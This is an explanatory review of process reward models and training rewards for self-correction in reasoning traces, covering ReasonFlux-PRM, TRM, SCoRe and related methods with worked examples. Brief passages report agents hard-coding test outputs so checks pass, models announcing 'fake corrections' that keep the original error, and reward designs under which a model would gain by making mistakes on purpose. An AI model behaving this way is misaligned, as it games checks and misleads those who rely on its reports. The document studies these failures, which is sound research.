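Zou and colleagues first tested whether existing PRMs could score thinking traces. For each of 1,000 problems, they took one trace from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM score every step. The two models' average trace scores largely overlapped, though DeepSeek-R1's tended to be higher. The PRM separated the two models more clearly when it scored only their final responses.

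The overlap alone doesn't prove that the PRM scored the traces poorly. A good PRM's scores should also overlap if both models reasoned about equally well, and the comparison included no independent grades of the traces to check whether they did.

A second experiment tested whether the scores were useful for choosing training data. Four PRMs each ranked about 59,000 Gemini traces, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000. On MATH-500, all four versions did worse than one trained on 1,000 examples picked by people, which scored 78.8%. The version trained on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's selection came closest, at 77.0%. The version trained on Math-Shepherd's selection scored 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% for a random selection.

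Zou and colleagues attribute this to the differences between thinking traces, in which models often backtrack, and the polished solutions the PRMs were trained on. That explanation fits Math-Shepherd's tendency to reject repaired solutions, but there may be other reasons. For example, a high average score could indicate an easy problem, from which a model may learn little.

### Three scores for each thinking step

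ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict a reward that combines several scores. Let *x* be the question, *s*ₜ step *t* of the thinking trace, *a* the final response and *a*ₜ its step *t*. Each thinking step receives three scores:

$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}\bigl(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\bigr) \qquad\qquad r_t^{\text{qual}} = J(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a)$$

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau\bigr)}$$

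Here Φ is a model that turns text into a vector, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is high when the texts are alike.

The alignment score measures how closely a thinking step resembles the final response. It is meant to penalise steps that are off topic or made up. In the divisibility example, the response might have four steps: count 15 multiples of 4, count 10 multiples of 6, subtract the 5 numbers counted twice to get 20, and calculate 60 − 20 = 40. The formula compares steps in the same position, so it would pair step 4 of the trace, 60 − 25 = 35, with 60 − 20 = 40. They differ only in their numbers, so the wrong step would probably score well. Step 5 of the trace, which repairs the error, would have no partner. Zou and colleagues assume that the trace and the response have the same number of steps, which is seldom true of real traces.

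Scoring by similarity can also penalise a useful detour. Suppose that after reaching 35 the model checks the numbers from 1 to 12 by hand and finds that 8 of them are divisible by neither 4 nor 6. The pattern repeats five times up to 60, so the answer must be 40, not 35. The final response would probably leave out this check, so the steps that exposed the mistake would get low alignment scores.

Zou and colleagues added the quality score to avoid penalising such steps too heavily. A judge model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, rates each step for correctness, coherence and progress toward the answer, given the question, the earlier steps and the final response. Only this score, of the three, can directly credit step 5 for correcting the double count, and only if the judge detects the repair. GPT-4o often misjudged steps in Yang and colleagues' study.

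The coherence score is high when a step resembles the one before it more than it resembles steps from unrelated traces (the set 𝒩). The constant τ controls how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. Step 4 follows from the wrong total in step 3, so it would score well. Step 5 is still about the same numbers, so its score should be only a little lower, but the score could drop more when a model abandons its method and starts afresh.

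### How the weighting treats an error and its repair

The step's reward is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights from a softmax, a function that gives larger numbers more weight:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_{k} \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_t^j}}\; r_t^k$$

The table applies this to steps 3 to 5 of the example, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Step | Alignment | Quality | Coherence | Step reward |
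|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. 25 in total | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 4. 60 − 25 = 35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5. "Wait", so 20 in total | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The judge scores all three steps correctly in this example, yet the mistake and its repair earn almost the same reward, and the step that builds on the mistake earns the most. This happens because the softmax gives less weight to low scores. The quality score has a weight of 45% at step 5, where it is high, but only 20% at step 3, where it is low. A low score therefore reduces the reward only a little, whether the step is a repair that looks unlike the final response or a fluent mistake. Other numbers would give a different order, but two of the three scores measure resemblance, and a wrong step can resemble its neighbours as closely as a correct one.

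The scale of the scores also matters because coherence is the logarithm of a ratio and has no fixed upper limit. A coherence score of 4 at step 3 would take 94% of the weight, and the judge's verdict would hardly count. Zou and colleagues may have rescaled the terms, since the step scores they report for the trained PRM all lie between 0 and 1.

### Solving the problem again from an outline

The remaining part of the reward covers the whole trace. GPT-4o condenses the trace and response into an outline of the strategy, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then attempts the problem five times by following that outline. The trajectory-level reward, *r*^final, is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer.

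This can help distinguish a repaired trace from a lucky one. An outline of the repaired trace would include subtracting the numbers counted twice, and a model that followed it should reach 40. An outline of the lucky trace would omit that step, so a model that followed it strictly would get 35. But an outline of a clean trace would look much like that of the repaired one, so the two traces would receive about the same reward, even though only one of them made a mistake and fixed it.

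The prompt for writing outlines lists "correcting mistakes" among the steps an outline may include, but the reward depends on whether the outline leads to correct answers. That depends partly on the solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may solve an easy problem with a poor outline or fail on a hard one despite a good outline.

The PRM, written *R*, learns to predict both rewards by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a) - r_t^{\text{step}}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}}\bigl(R(x, y) - r^{\text{final}}\bigr)^2$$

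where *y* is the trace and response together, and the two λs set the balance between the parts. The PRM reads the final response *a* when it scores a thinking step, so in this form it can only score finished outputs. It could not guide a beam search through unfinished traces, as RSP can.

Zou and colleagues show the trained PRM's scores for two traces on one algebra problem. In the first, the model minimises −*a*² when it should maximise it. The step score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 at that mistake and stays below 0.30 for the rest of the trace. In the second, the model solves the problem correctly and then double-checks its work, and the checking steps score between 0.93 and 0.99. So the PRM located an error and didn't penalise a check. Neither trace contains a repair, so the examples don't show whether the score would recover after one.

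### Choosing data for fine-tuning

Zou and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning experiment with 1,000 traces selected by the 7-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Who or what picked the data | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| People | 78.8% | 41.4% |
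| ReasonFlux-PRM | 84.8% | 47.5% |

The lead over human-picked data is 30 problems on MATH-500 and 12 questions on GPQA-Diamond. The second difference is small enough to be chance.

It is also unclear which traces ReasonFlux-PRM ranked. One appendix to the paper lists the same 59,000 Gemini traces that the other PRMs ranked. Another lists OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces that also supplied the PRM's training data. If the second appendix is right, some of the gain may come from a better pool of traces rather than better selection.

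For this selection, a trace's score is the mean of its predicted step rewards plus α times its predicted trajectory-level reward. Zou and colleagues tried four values of α. The AIME columns below give the number of problems solved.

| α | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AIME 2025 (15 problems) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 81.2% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 5 | 83.6% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 84.8% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 6 | 83.2% |

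The lowest weight did worst on all three tests, which suggests that the trajectory-level reward helps. The results for the other three weights differ by at most two AIME problems, too few to show which is best. The paper's main results for ReasonFlux-PRM are 40.0% on AIME 2024, or 12 problems, and 84.8% on MATH-500, but no row of this table has both. Either the main results combine different weights, or results vary between repeated runs by about as much as they vary between weights.

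The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three step scores, so it can't show how much the judge contributed. The results also don't show how many of the selected traces contained repairs. A model fine-tuned on traces learns to imitate them, so a selection with few repairs would give it few examples of self-correction. Zou and colleagues also used the PRM to choose among answers and as a reward in reinforcement learning.

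### Rewards for well-organised reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model (TRM) on comparisons between whole traces. A language model first linked each step to the earlier steps it depended on. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared two traces for the same problem on four criteria: how efficient and coherent the overall structure was, and how concise and valid the individual steps were. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the traces. TRM learned from about 103,000 such pairs by minimising −log σ(*R*₊ − *R*₋), where *R*₊ and *R*₋ are its scores for the preferred and rejected traces and σ converts the difference to a probability.

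Every trace in the training data has a correct answer, so TRM can't simply learn to recognise right answers. The criteria penalise illogical shortcuts, so they would favour the repaired example over the lucky one on coherence. They would favour a clean trace over both. They also penalise repeated restarts and unnecessary rechecking, but not reflection that guides later steps.

TRM agreed with the preferences on 88.6% of 1,497 held-out pairs, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM and 46.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. TRM's lead was expected because it had trained on the same kind of preferences. ReasonFlux-PRM's lower figure shows that two models built for thinking traces can disagree substantially about which trace is better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ReasonFlux-PRM's focus on individual steps.

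Using TRM to choose among 16 traces raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% for a single trace to 64.0%. TRM may achieve this without recognising repairs. Rezazadeh and Davoodi found that incorrect traces tend to contain more persistent, late backtracking, so choosing tidy traces will often yield a correct answer.

In reinforcement learning, TRM's score affects the reward only when the answer is right:

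$$r = r_v\,\bigl(0.8 + 0.2\,\sigma(r_t)\bigr)$$

Here *r*ᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r*ₜ is TRM's score for the trace. A trace that fixes one of two mistakes and still ends with the wrong answer gets a reward of 0. Correct traces get between 0.8 and 1, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so small differences in TRM's score can have a large effect. If a group consisted of a clean trace with a reward of 0.92 and a repaired one with 0.88, their advantages would be 1 and −1. Training would then discourage the repaired trace as strongly as if its answer had been wrong. A clean trace is better, but mistakes can't be ruled out in advance, and this reward could train the model to check for them less often.

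A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.0% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.0% when training rewarded only the final answer.

### Rewards tied to the task or the answer

Other recent rewards judge traces outside mathematics. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores traces for open-ended requests against a checklist. GPT-4o writes the checklist from a pair of responses, listing what made the preferred one better, such as attention to the user's intent or constraints. A judge then rates the whole trace on each item, and the researchers subtract the part of the score that the quality of the final answer predicts. A model can satisfy an item about a constraint whether it forgot the constraint and later remembered it or never forgot it at all. In pairwise comparisons across five models of 3 to 8 billion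 parameters, the versions trained with the added checklist reward won 8 to 11 percentage points more often than they lost to the versions trained without it.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a reward for a task in which a model locates an object in an image. The reward is the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the reference answer after reading its own trace. In the divisibility example, this reward would be high after a trace that corrected its total to 20, and probably low after one that stopped at 35, even if the model then answered 40. It could therefore penalise some lucky answers without locating any errors. It would treat clean and repaired traces alike, since both support the answer 40.

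*R2-Write* (2026), which studies writing tasks, comes closer to assessing repair. For each passage of reflection and revision, its evaluation checks whether the problem the model identified is real, whether the proposed revision fits the task's criteria, and whether the final text makes that revision. Training with a reward for the thinking process raised scores on these checks and shortened the traces by 20%.

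### Trained on traces, or aware of recovery

Training on thinking traces adapts a verifier to their length and style. A verifier is recovery-aware only if its labels or design distinguish a corrected mistake from one that remains. The table shows that a verifier can have either property without the other.

| Verifier | Trained on long thinking traces | Labels or design cover repair |
|---|---|---|
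| Math-Shepherd | No | No |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | Yes | No |
| TRM | Yes | No |
| RSP | No | Yes |
| PRM by Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

ReasonFlux-PRM may still credit some repairs, because its judge can detect them, and TRM may score a trace with a useful correction above one with a gap. But neither was trained on labels that mark where a mistake was fixed. Better fine-tuning data or answer selection doesn't show that they detect repairs, because both improvements could come from rewarding relevant, orderly reasoning. A more direct test would compare their scores on error-free and repaired solutions, as Yang and colleagues did with three older PRMs.

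## How can a real repair be told from an apparent one?

A model can write "wait" without correcting anything, so a verifier that rewards repairs has to check that a repair took place. In a real repair, the model corrects an actual error by replacing the wrong claim with a right one, and it doesn't rely on the old claim in later steps.

Step 5 of the divisibility example, which corrects the total from 25 to 20, does all of this. Each version below fails in a different way.

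| What goes wrong | Version of step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The "error" wasn't an error | "Wait, there are only 14 multiples of 4, so the total is 24." | 60 − 24 = 36 |
| The claim doesn't change | "Wait, the 5 multiples of 12 are in both groups. The total is still 25." | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| The new claim is also wrong | "Wait, I counted the 5 multiples of 12 twice, so the total is 15." | 60 − 15 = 45 |
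| The next step uses the old claim | "Wait, I counted the 5 multiples of 12 twice, so the total is 20." | 60 − 25 = 35 |

A vaguer version, "Wait, let me check. 15 + 10 = 25, so the total is right," neither finds the error nor changes the total.

In the last row, step 5 makes the same correction as in the successful trace, and the failure appears only in step 6. A verifier can therefore give step 5 only provisional credit, which it may have to withdraw after step 6.

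The model can repair an error without explaining it. If it drops the 25, counts the numbers from 1 to 12 by hand and reaches 40 without mentioning double counting, it has still made a repair, because nothing depends on the 25 any more.

A model can find the wrong step in a solution without understanding the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic, a model that reviews solutions, that flagged the same step as human annotators in a problem about counting handshakes. It then changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12. The researchers therefore gave critics credit only if they found the wrong step and supplied a correction that led to a valid solution.

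### True, refused and fake corrections

*FoE* examines what a reasoning model does when someone tells it about a mistake. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then solve the problem again in the same trace, so the researchers compared first solutions with later ones. They used Qwen3-8B on mathematics and science problems and inserted prompts signalling errors from the first 20% of the reasoning. They then sorted the model's responses into three classes:

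- In a true correction, the model identifies the error and fixes it.
- In a refusal to correct, the model denies the error or simply leaves it in place.
- In a fake correction, the model changes the wording but keeps reasoning from the original mistake.

| Response | First solution | Later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | about 4.7% |
| Refusal to correct | 0.5% | 31.1% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |

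The 4.7% is what remains after subtracting the other two shares; the paper doesn't state it. Even in first solutions, almost a third of responses were fake corrections, so a verifier that credited every announced correction would often be wrong.

These figures describe how one model responds to a hint, and it may behave differently when it finds a mistake without one. The paper's main text also doesn't specify who or what sorted the responses, although telling a fake correction from a real one is the hard part of the sorting. The drop in later solutions may have several causes. By then, the model has written much more text that builds on the early error. It may also have switched to a method that doesn't use the faulty claim, in which case leaving the claim uncorrected does little harm. Still, later solutions rarely turned a wrong first answer into a right one.

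A correction can also be genuine but too narrow. Suppose step 5 read, "Wait, the answer should be 40, not 35." That changes the answer but leaves the 25 in place, and the 25 would probably reappear if a follow-up question asked how many numbers are divisible by 4 or 6. In *FoE*'s hand-correction experiments, an earlier error left in place soon produced at least one new error in 84% of cases. Correcting the root error instead made the tree of errors stemming from it 58% smaller.

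*FoE* also measures how far a reflection gets towards a repair. A stronger model writes the shortest series of steps that would correct the mistake, and a judge counts how many of them the reflection completes in order. For the divisibility example, the steps might be to notice the overlap, count the 5 shared numbers, correct the total to 20 and recalculate the answer. A reflection that completed only the first step would score 1/4. From the first solution to the last, this score fell by 82% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the measure covers only the reflection, so a trace that corrected the total to 20 and then calculated 60 − 25 could still score 3/4.

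### Checking what later steps rely on

A verifier has to examine the steps after a correction to tell whether it lasted. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule for AudioProcessBench, a later step with no new error of its own is wrong only if it uses an earlier error as a premise to advance the argument.

Suppose a trace wrongly claims that a dog barks in a recording. A later step that chooses an answer because of the bark counts as wrong and gets the same error type as the original claim. A later step counts as correct if it merely restates the reasoning so far, or if it corrects, retracts, contradicts or abandons the claim about the dog.

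If step 5 of the divisibility example corrects the total to 20 but step 6 then calculates 60 − 25, the rule marks step 5 correct and step 6 wrong. The rule is less clear about the failed check, "15 + 10 = 25, so the total is right," because it allows steps that restate an earlier sum but penalises steps that actively reinforce an error. Yang and colleagues' rules are stricter here and mark a failed recheck as wrong.

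People seem able to apply the rule consistently, at least in easy cases. In a sample of 200 traces on which two judge models had agreed, two human annotators agreed on more than 95% of the error positions. The benchmark's traces average only six steps, though. In a long thinking trace, a model may return to a discarded number hundreds of lines later, and a verifier would have to recognise that the number had been discarded.

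The labels also don't mark which steps are repairs. A step that fixes the double count and a step that just doesn't use the 25 are both labeled "correct". A verifier trained on these labels could learn to spot steps that build on an error without learning what makes later steps stop depending on it.

### Did the agent notice by itself?

Agents receive feedback from the software they operate, which can alert them to mistakes they hadn't noticed. Rahman and colleagues had judge models read what each agent wrote after its first mistake. The judges recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged the mistake and, if so, whether it had noticed the mistake itself or was only reacting to an error message.

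When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually only after an error message. In about one run in seven, they caught it when nothing had visibly failed. This matters for mathematics because a model working without tools gets no error messages and has to find its mistakes by rereading or recalculating.

Rereading may not help a model much if the belief that caused the mistake hasn't changed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, four of the six models that had written traces were worse at judging their own traces than other models' traces. The gap was largest for the two strongest of the six.

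The measure depends on what agents write. Rahman and colleagues consider their 38.5% figure for unnoticed mistakes a lower bound because the judges need to see an agent's reasoning. But the judges could count an agent that silently fixed a mistake as not having noticed it, which would make the figure too high.

Agents can acknowledge a mistake without repairing it, as the terminal agents' low recovery rate showed. In one of the study's failure types, agents recognise trouble but carry on with the same approach, which is like writing "wait" and keeping the 25. Another type is the superficial fix, such as hard-coding the output that a test expects. Such fixes remove the error message but leave the fault in place, so a passing test doesn't prove that the repair is real.

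### Why finding the first error is not enough

*ProcessBench* (2024) requires a verifier to identify only the earliest wrong step in a solution, or to return −1 if every step is correct. It excludes later steps because their correctness can be ambiguous, as with step 4 of the divisibility example.

This makes the benchmark simpler to label but leaves out repairs. The correct answer is step 3 for both the repaired trace and the failed trace that stops at 35. In the earlier worked example of RSP, the verifier designed by Gan and colleagues, the scores with and without repair differ only after step 3. If the verifier reports the first step that scores below 0.5, it gets full marks on both traces. A verifier could assign random scores from step 4 onwards without lowering its benchmark score.

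The stricter test in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* shows whether a critic can correct a mistake itself, but not whether it recognises a correction already in the trace, so it doesn't fill this gap.

AudioProcessBench comes closer because it requires a verdict on every step, but it breaks down its results by error type and has no separate score for repairs. Yang and colleagues' comparison of error-free and repaired solutions does isolate repairs. However, all of its solutions have right answers, so a PRM that accepted everything would score 100% on both sets.

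### A test with matched traces

A better test, proposed here, would use four versions of a trace for each problem: clean, repaired, unrepaired and falsely repaired. In the falsely repaired version, a correction would be announced but the reasoning would still rely on the mistake. A verifier accepts a trace if the score it gives after the last step is above a fixed threshold. The table shows how four simple verifiers would respond.

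| Verifier | Clean | Repaired | Unrepaired | Falsely repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Rejects any trace with an error | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Treats "wait" as a repair | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Recognises real repairs | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The verifiers in the second and third rows each get three of the four traces right, so overall accuracy would hide the fact that they have opposite faults. Two separate rates would reveal it:

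$$\text{missed repairs} = \frac{\text{repaired traces rejected}}{\text{all repaired traces}} \qquad \text{wrongly credited repairs} = \frac{\text{falsely repaired traces accepted}}{\text{all falsely repaired traces}}$$

A verifier that rejects any trace containing an error never credits an apparent repair, but it also misses every real one. A verifier that counts the word "wait" as evidence of a repair credits real and apparent repairs alike.

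The other two versions help explain these rates. If a verifier rejects 30% of repaired traces and 30% of the matching clean ones, the repairs probably aren't causing the rejections. If it accepts many unrepaired traces, it may be overlooking the original mistake, in which case its acceptance of repaired traces is weak evidence that it recognises repairs.

The test would also need to rule out shortcuts. If every repaired trace ended in 40 and every falsely repaired one in 35, a verifier could pass by checking only the final answer. Some of the unrepaired and falsely repaired traces should therefore reach 40 by an unexplained jump. Similarly, some clean traces should contain a harmless check that begins with "wait", and some real repairs should avoid the word.

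Models could write most of the material. As in the *FoE* experiment, researchers could stop a trace just after a mistake, insert a hint and sample many continuations. Some would contain real corrections and others false ones, all after the same mistake and hint. Restarting from just before the mistake would supply versions without it. Human annotators would then sort the traces by checking which total the later steps use. Sampling the false repairs would be safer than writing them by hand, because a verifier might learn to recognise the editor's style. This method would still show only whether a correction is real, not whether a model made the mistake on purpose to earn a reward for fixing it.

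The set of falsely repaired traces would have to be fairly large. If a verifier accepts about 10% of false repairs, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes nearly 400 such traces. With 30, the size of one year's AIME set, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to distinguish this verifier from one that accepts 20%.

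## How are models rewarded for effective reflection?

Whether a repair is real depends on what the later steps rely on, which is hard to check automatically during training. Most rewards for reflection use a simpler check of whether the answer was right before and after the model reflected. This gives four cases. The model can correct a wrong answer, as in the divisibility example (from 35 to 40), keep a right answer, change a right answer to a wrong one, or stay wrong.

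Researchers have based these rewards on four kinds of evidence. SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), rewards improvement between two separate attempts. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) and *M3-AD* (2026) reward a marked passage of reflection for its effect on the answer. RLERR, from *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge model to grade the reflection. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts the reflections that make a reference response more likely.

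| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Known answer |
| SCoRe, second attempt | 11 | 1 | −10 | 0 | Known answer, two attempts |
| SRPO, reflection | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | Known answer, marked reflection |
| M3-AD, reflection | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Known answer, marked reflection |
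| RLERR | 6 to 8 | Up to 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 5 | Judge model |
| OPERA, one reflection | 0.46 | 0 or 0.46 | 0 | 0 or 0.46 | Reference response, reflection words |

The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. RLERR's figures come from the judge's scoring guide and aren't fixed rewards. Jiang and colleagues use their reflection reward only for writing tasks, so the OPERA row uses a hypothetical question with one right answer. It assumes that a repair makes that answer more likely and that spoiling the answer makes it less likely.

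### Improvement between two attempts

In SCoRe, the model answers a problem, then is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct it. The instruction is the same whether or not the answer was right. Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 held-out MATH problems on the first attempt but 41.4% on the second, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

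Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of corrections. Some versions still changed right answers to wrong ones, while others rarely changed anything. One version, trained on examples that included right answers kept unchanged, never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Fine-tuning also taught the model to fix the original model's mistakes, but it got worse at fixing its own as training went on.

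With reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own current mistakes. But when researchers rewarded only the second attempt's answer, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. The reward doesn't favour either strategy, but only learning to correct helps when the model gets a new problem wrong.

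SCoRe was built to prevent this collapse, and it trains in two stages. Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_2 - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where *r*₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other term is a penalty that grows as the model's first attempts at problem *x* drift away from those of the original model. The first attempts therefore stay about as flawed as before, and the model can raise its reward only by improving on them. Stage II trains both attempts, with the rewards

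$$R_1 = r_1 \qquad\qquad R_2 = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

The second term of *R*₂ is a correction bonus. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10, so changing a wrong answer to a correct one gives a reward of 1 + 10 = 11, and changing a correct answer to a wrong one gives 0 − 10 = −10.

The first attempt gets credit only for its own answer. If it also got the second attempt's full reward, a mistake followed by a fix would earn 11 in total and two right answers only 2, so the model would gain by making mistakes on purpose. When Kumar and colleagues passed 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with a smaller bonus of α = 1, the model again stopped correcting itself.

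After training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The headline gain of 15.6 points is the increase in second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy, which went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Second-attempt accuracy itself rose by 23.0 points.

Most of the 15.6-point gain came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, or six more problems out of 500. But it also had fewer wrong answers to fix, and the share of those it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, most of the gain came from fixing wrong answers. After training, an older Gemini model fixed its answers to 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9%, and changed right answers to wrong ones on 3.0%,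 down from 4.9%.

The bonus made a modest difference. Removing it lowered second-attempt accuracy to 62.6%, with nine fewer problems solved. Removing Stage I lowered accuracy to 61.4%.

SCoRe compares only the answers of the two attempts. If the second attempt changes 35 to 40 without giving a reason, it earns the full reward of 11. If it corrects one of two errors but reaches another wrong answer, it earns nothing. The method also needs a clear boundary between attempts, which an ordinary thinking trace doesn't have.

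### The effect of a marked reflection

SRPO creates that boundary inside a single response. The model writes a first solution, a reflection between two markers, and a second solution. Wan and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images, including mathematical diagrams. They began by fine-tuning each model on about 10,000 examples in which a larger model, guided by the right answer, had written the reflection. The reward in reinforcement learning is then

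$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_1 + I_{\text{eff}} + I_{\text{tags}} + 0.1\,f_{\text{len}}$$

*I*_eff, shown in the table, rewards the reflection's effect. The format and tag terms reward correct layout, and *f*_len is highest when the response is about twice as long as the original.

The reward for the first solution changes the ranking. Together with *I*_eff, it gives 0.75 when a right answer stays right, 0.5 when a wrong answer is corrected, 0.25 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when a wrong answer stays wrong. A response that is right throughout therefore earns more than one that corrects an error. A response that abandons a right answer also earns more than one that was never right, although both end with a wrong answer.

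SRPO gives one reward to the whole response, so training with GRPO reinforces or discourages a wrong first solution and its correction together. SCoRe instead rewards each attempt separately.

Across five tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5%, versus 49.8% for ordinary GRPO. It still averaged 52.0% without *I*_eff, so other factors, such as the fine-tuning on reflections, must account for much of the lead.

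*M3-AD* applies a stricter reward to a different task, finding defects in photographs of industrial products. The model gains 1 for correcting a wrong answer and loses 1 for making a right answer wrong. It loses 0.5 for a reflection that changes nothing, but there is no penalty for skipping reflection. The paper describes a "larger penalty" for making a right answer wrong, but it is larger only than the 0.5 penalty.

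These rewards determine when reflection is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the first answer is wrong, and suppose the model repairs every error and never makes a right answer wrong. The expected reflection reward is *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above one-third. If the model repairs only 60% of its errors, *q* must be above 56%. If it repairs a third or fewer, this reward alone never makes reflection worthwhile, although fixing an answer still increases a separate reward for accuracy.

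The researchers compared four versions of the reflection reward, and models trained without a penalty for useless reflection tended to produce redundant reflections. Adding the reflection reward to the accuracy reward alone lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.7% to 74.3%, but adding it when training also rewarded consistent, well-formed output raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. Some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs. The reward also depends on a yes-or-no judgement about whether the product is defective, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, even if the reflection gives a bad reason.

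Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, apply a similar reward to written mathematics. Their model writes an answer and a critique that ends in a verdict. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and revises the answer otherwise. Training first improves the initial answer and the verdict, then the revision. The revision reward is highest for fixing a wrong answer, lower for trying and failing to fix one, lower still for needlessly revising a right answer, and lowest for spoiling a right answer. Making no revision earns 0.

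A pilot study of long traces from four reasoning models motivated the penalty for needless revision. Over 90% of the revisions in those traces did not change whether the answer was correct. With the new training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 46.6% with ordinary GRPO.

### What these rewards do to the first answer

A reward for correction can weaken the incentive to be right the first time. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, analyse this for models that answer a question about a video, look at it again and may then revise. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answer, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

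$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{final}}] = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{first}}] = \rho - (\rho+\delta)\,a$$

Suppose reflection repairs 30% of wrong first answers (ρ = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (δ = 0.1). Raising first-answer accuracy by 10 points then raises final accuracy by only 6, because reflection would have repaired 3 points of those errors anyway and spoils 1 point of the new right answers. A final-answer reward therefore undervalues a right first answer, and the gap grows as the model gets better at repairs. Rewarding only the improvement from first to final answer is worse, because the same 10-point gain would lower that reward by 4 points.

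The same calculation applies to M3-AD. With these values of ρ and δ, a model that always reflects gets an average reflection reward of −0.05 after a wrong first answer and −0.55 after a right one. A right first answer therefore gives a higher total reward only if the accuracy reward outweighs this 0.5 difference.

Lin and colleagues found some sign of this in training. With a final-answer reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's gain from reflection on one benchmark rose from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while its first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%. They call the effect "confidence erosion", although the model's first answers on this benchmark were about as accurate as before.

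Their alternative rewards the first answer only for correctness and scores the reflection separately. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 1, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and changing one wrong answer to another subtracts 0.2. If only the first two outcomes are possible, a change raises the expected reward only when the chance of a fix is above 60%. This is harsher than M3-AD, where the reward for fixing an answer equals the penalty for spoiling one.

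Lin and colleagues argue that separate credit isn't enough because the same network produces the first answer and the revision, so training one can damage the other. They give the first answer more weight whenever its accuracy falls too far below the original model's. They also keep the model close to earlier answers known to be correct, and remove the part of each reflection update that works against the first answer. On average, their method raised first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points and final accuracy by 3.7 points compared with final-answer training. The gain from reflection therefore shrank slightly even though the model improved, which makes that gain a poor target for training.

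### A judge's opinion of the reflection

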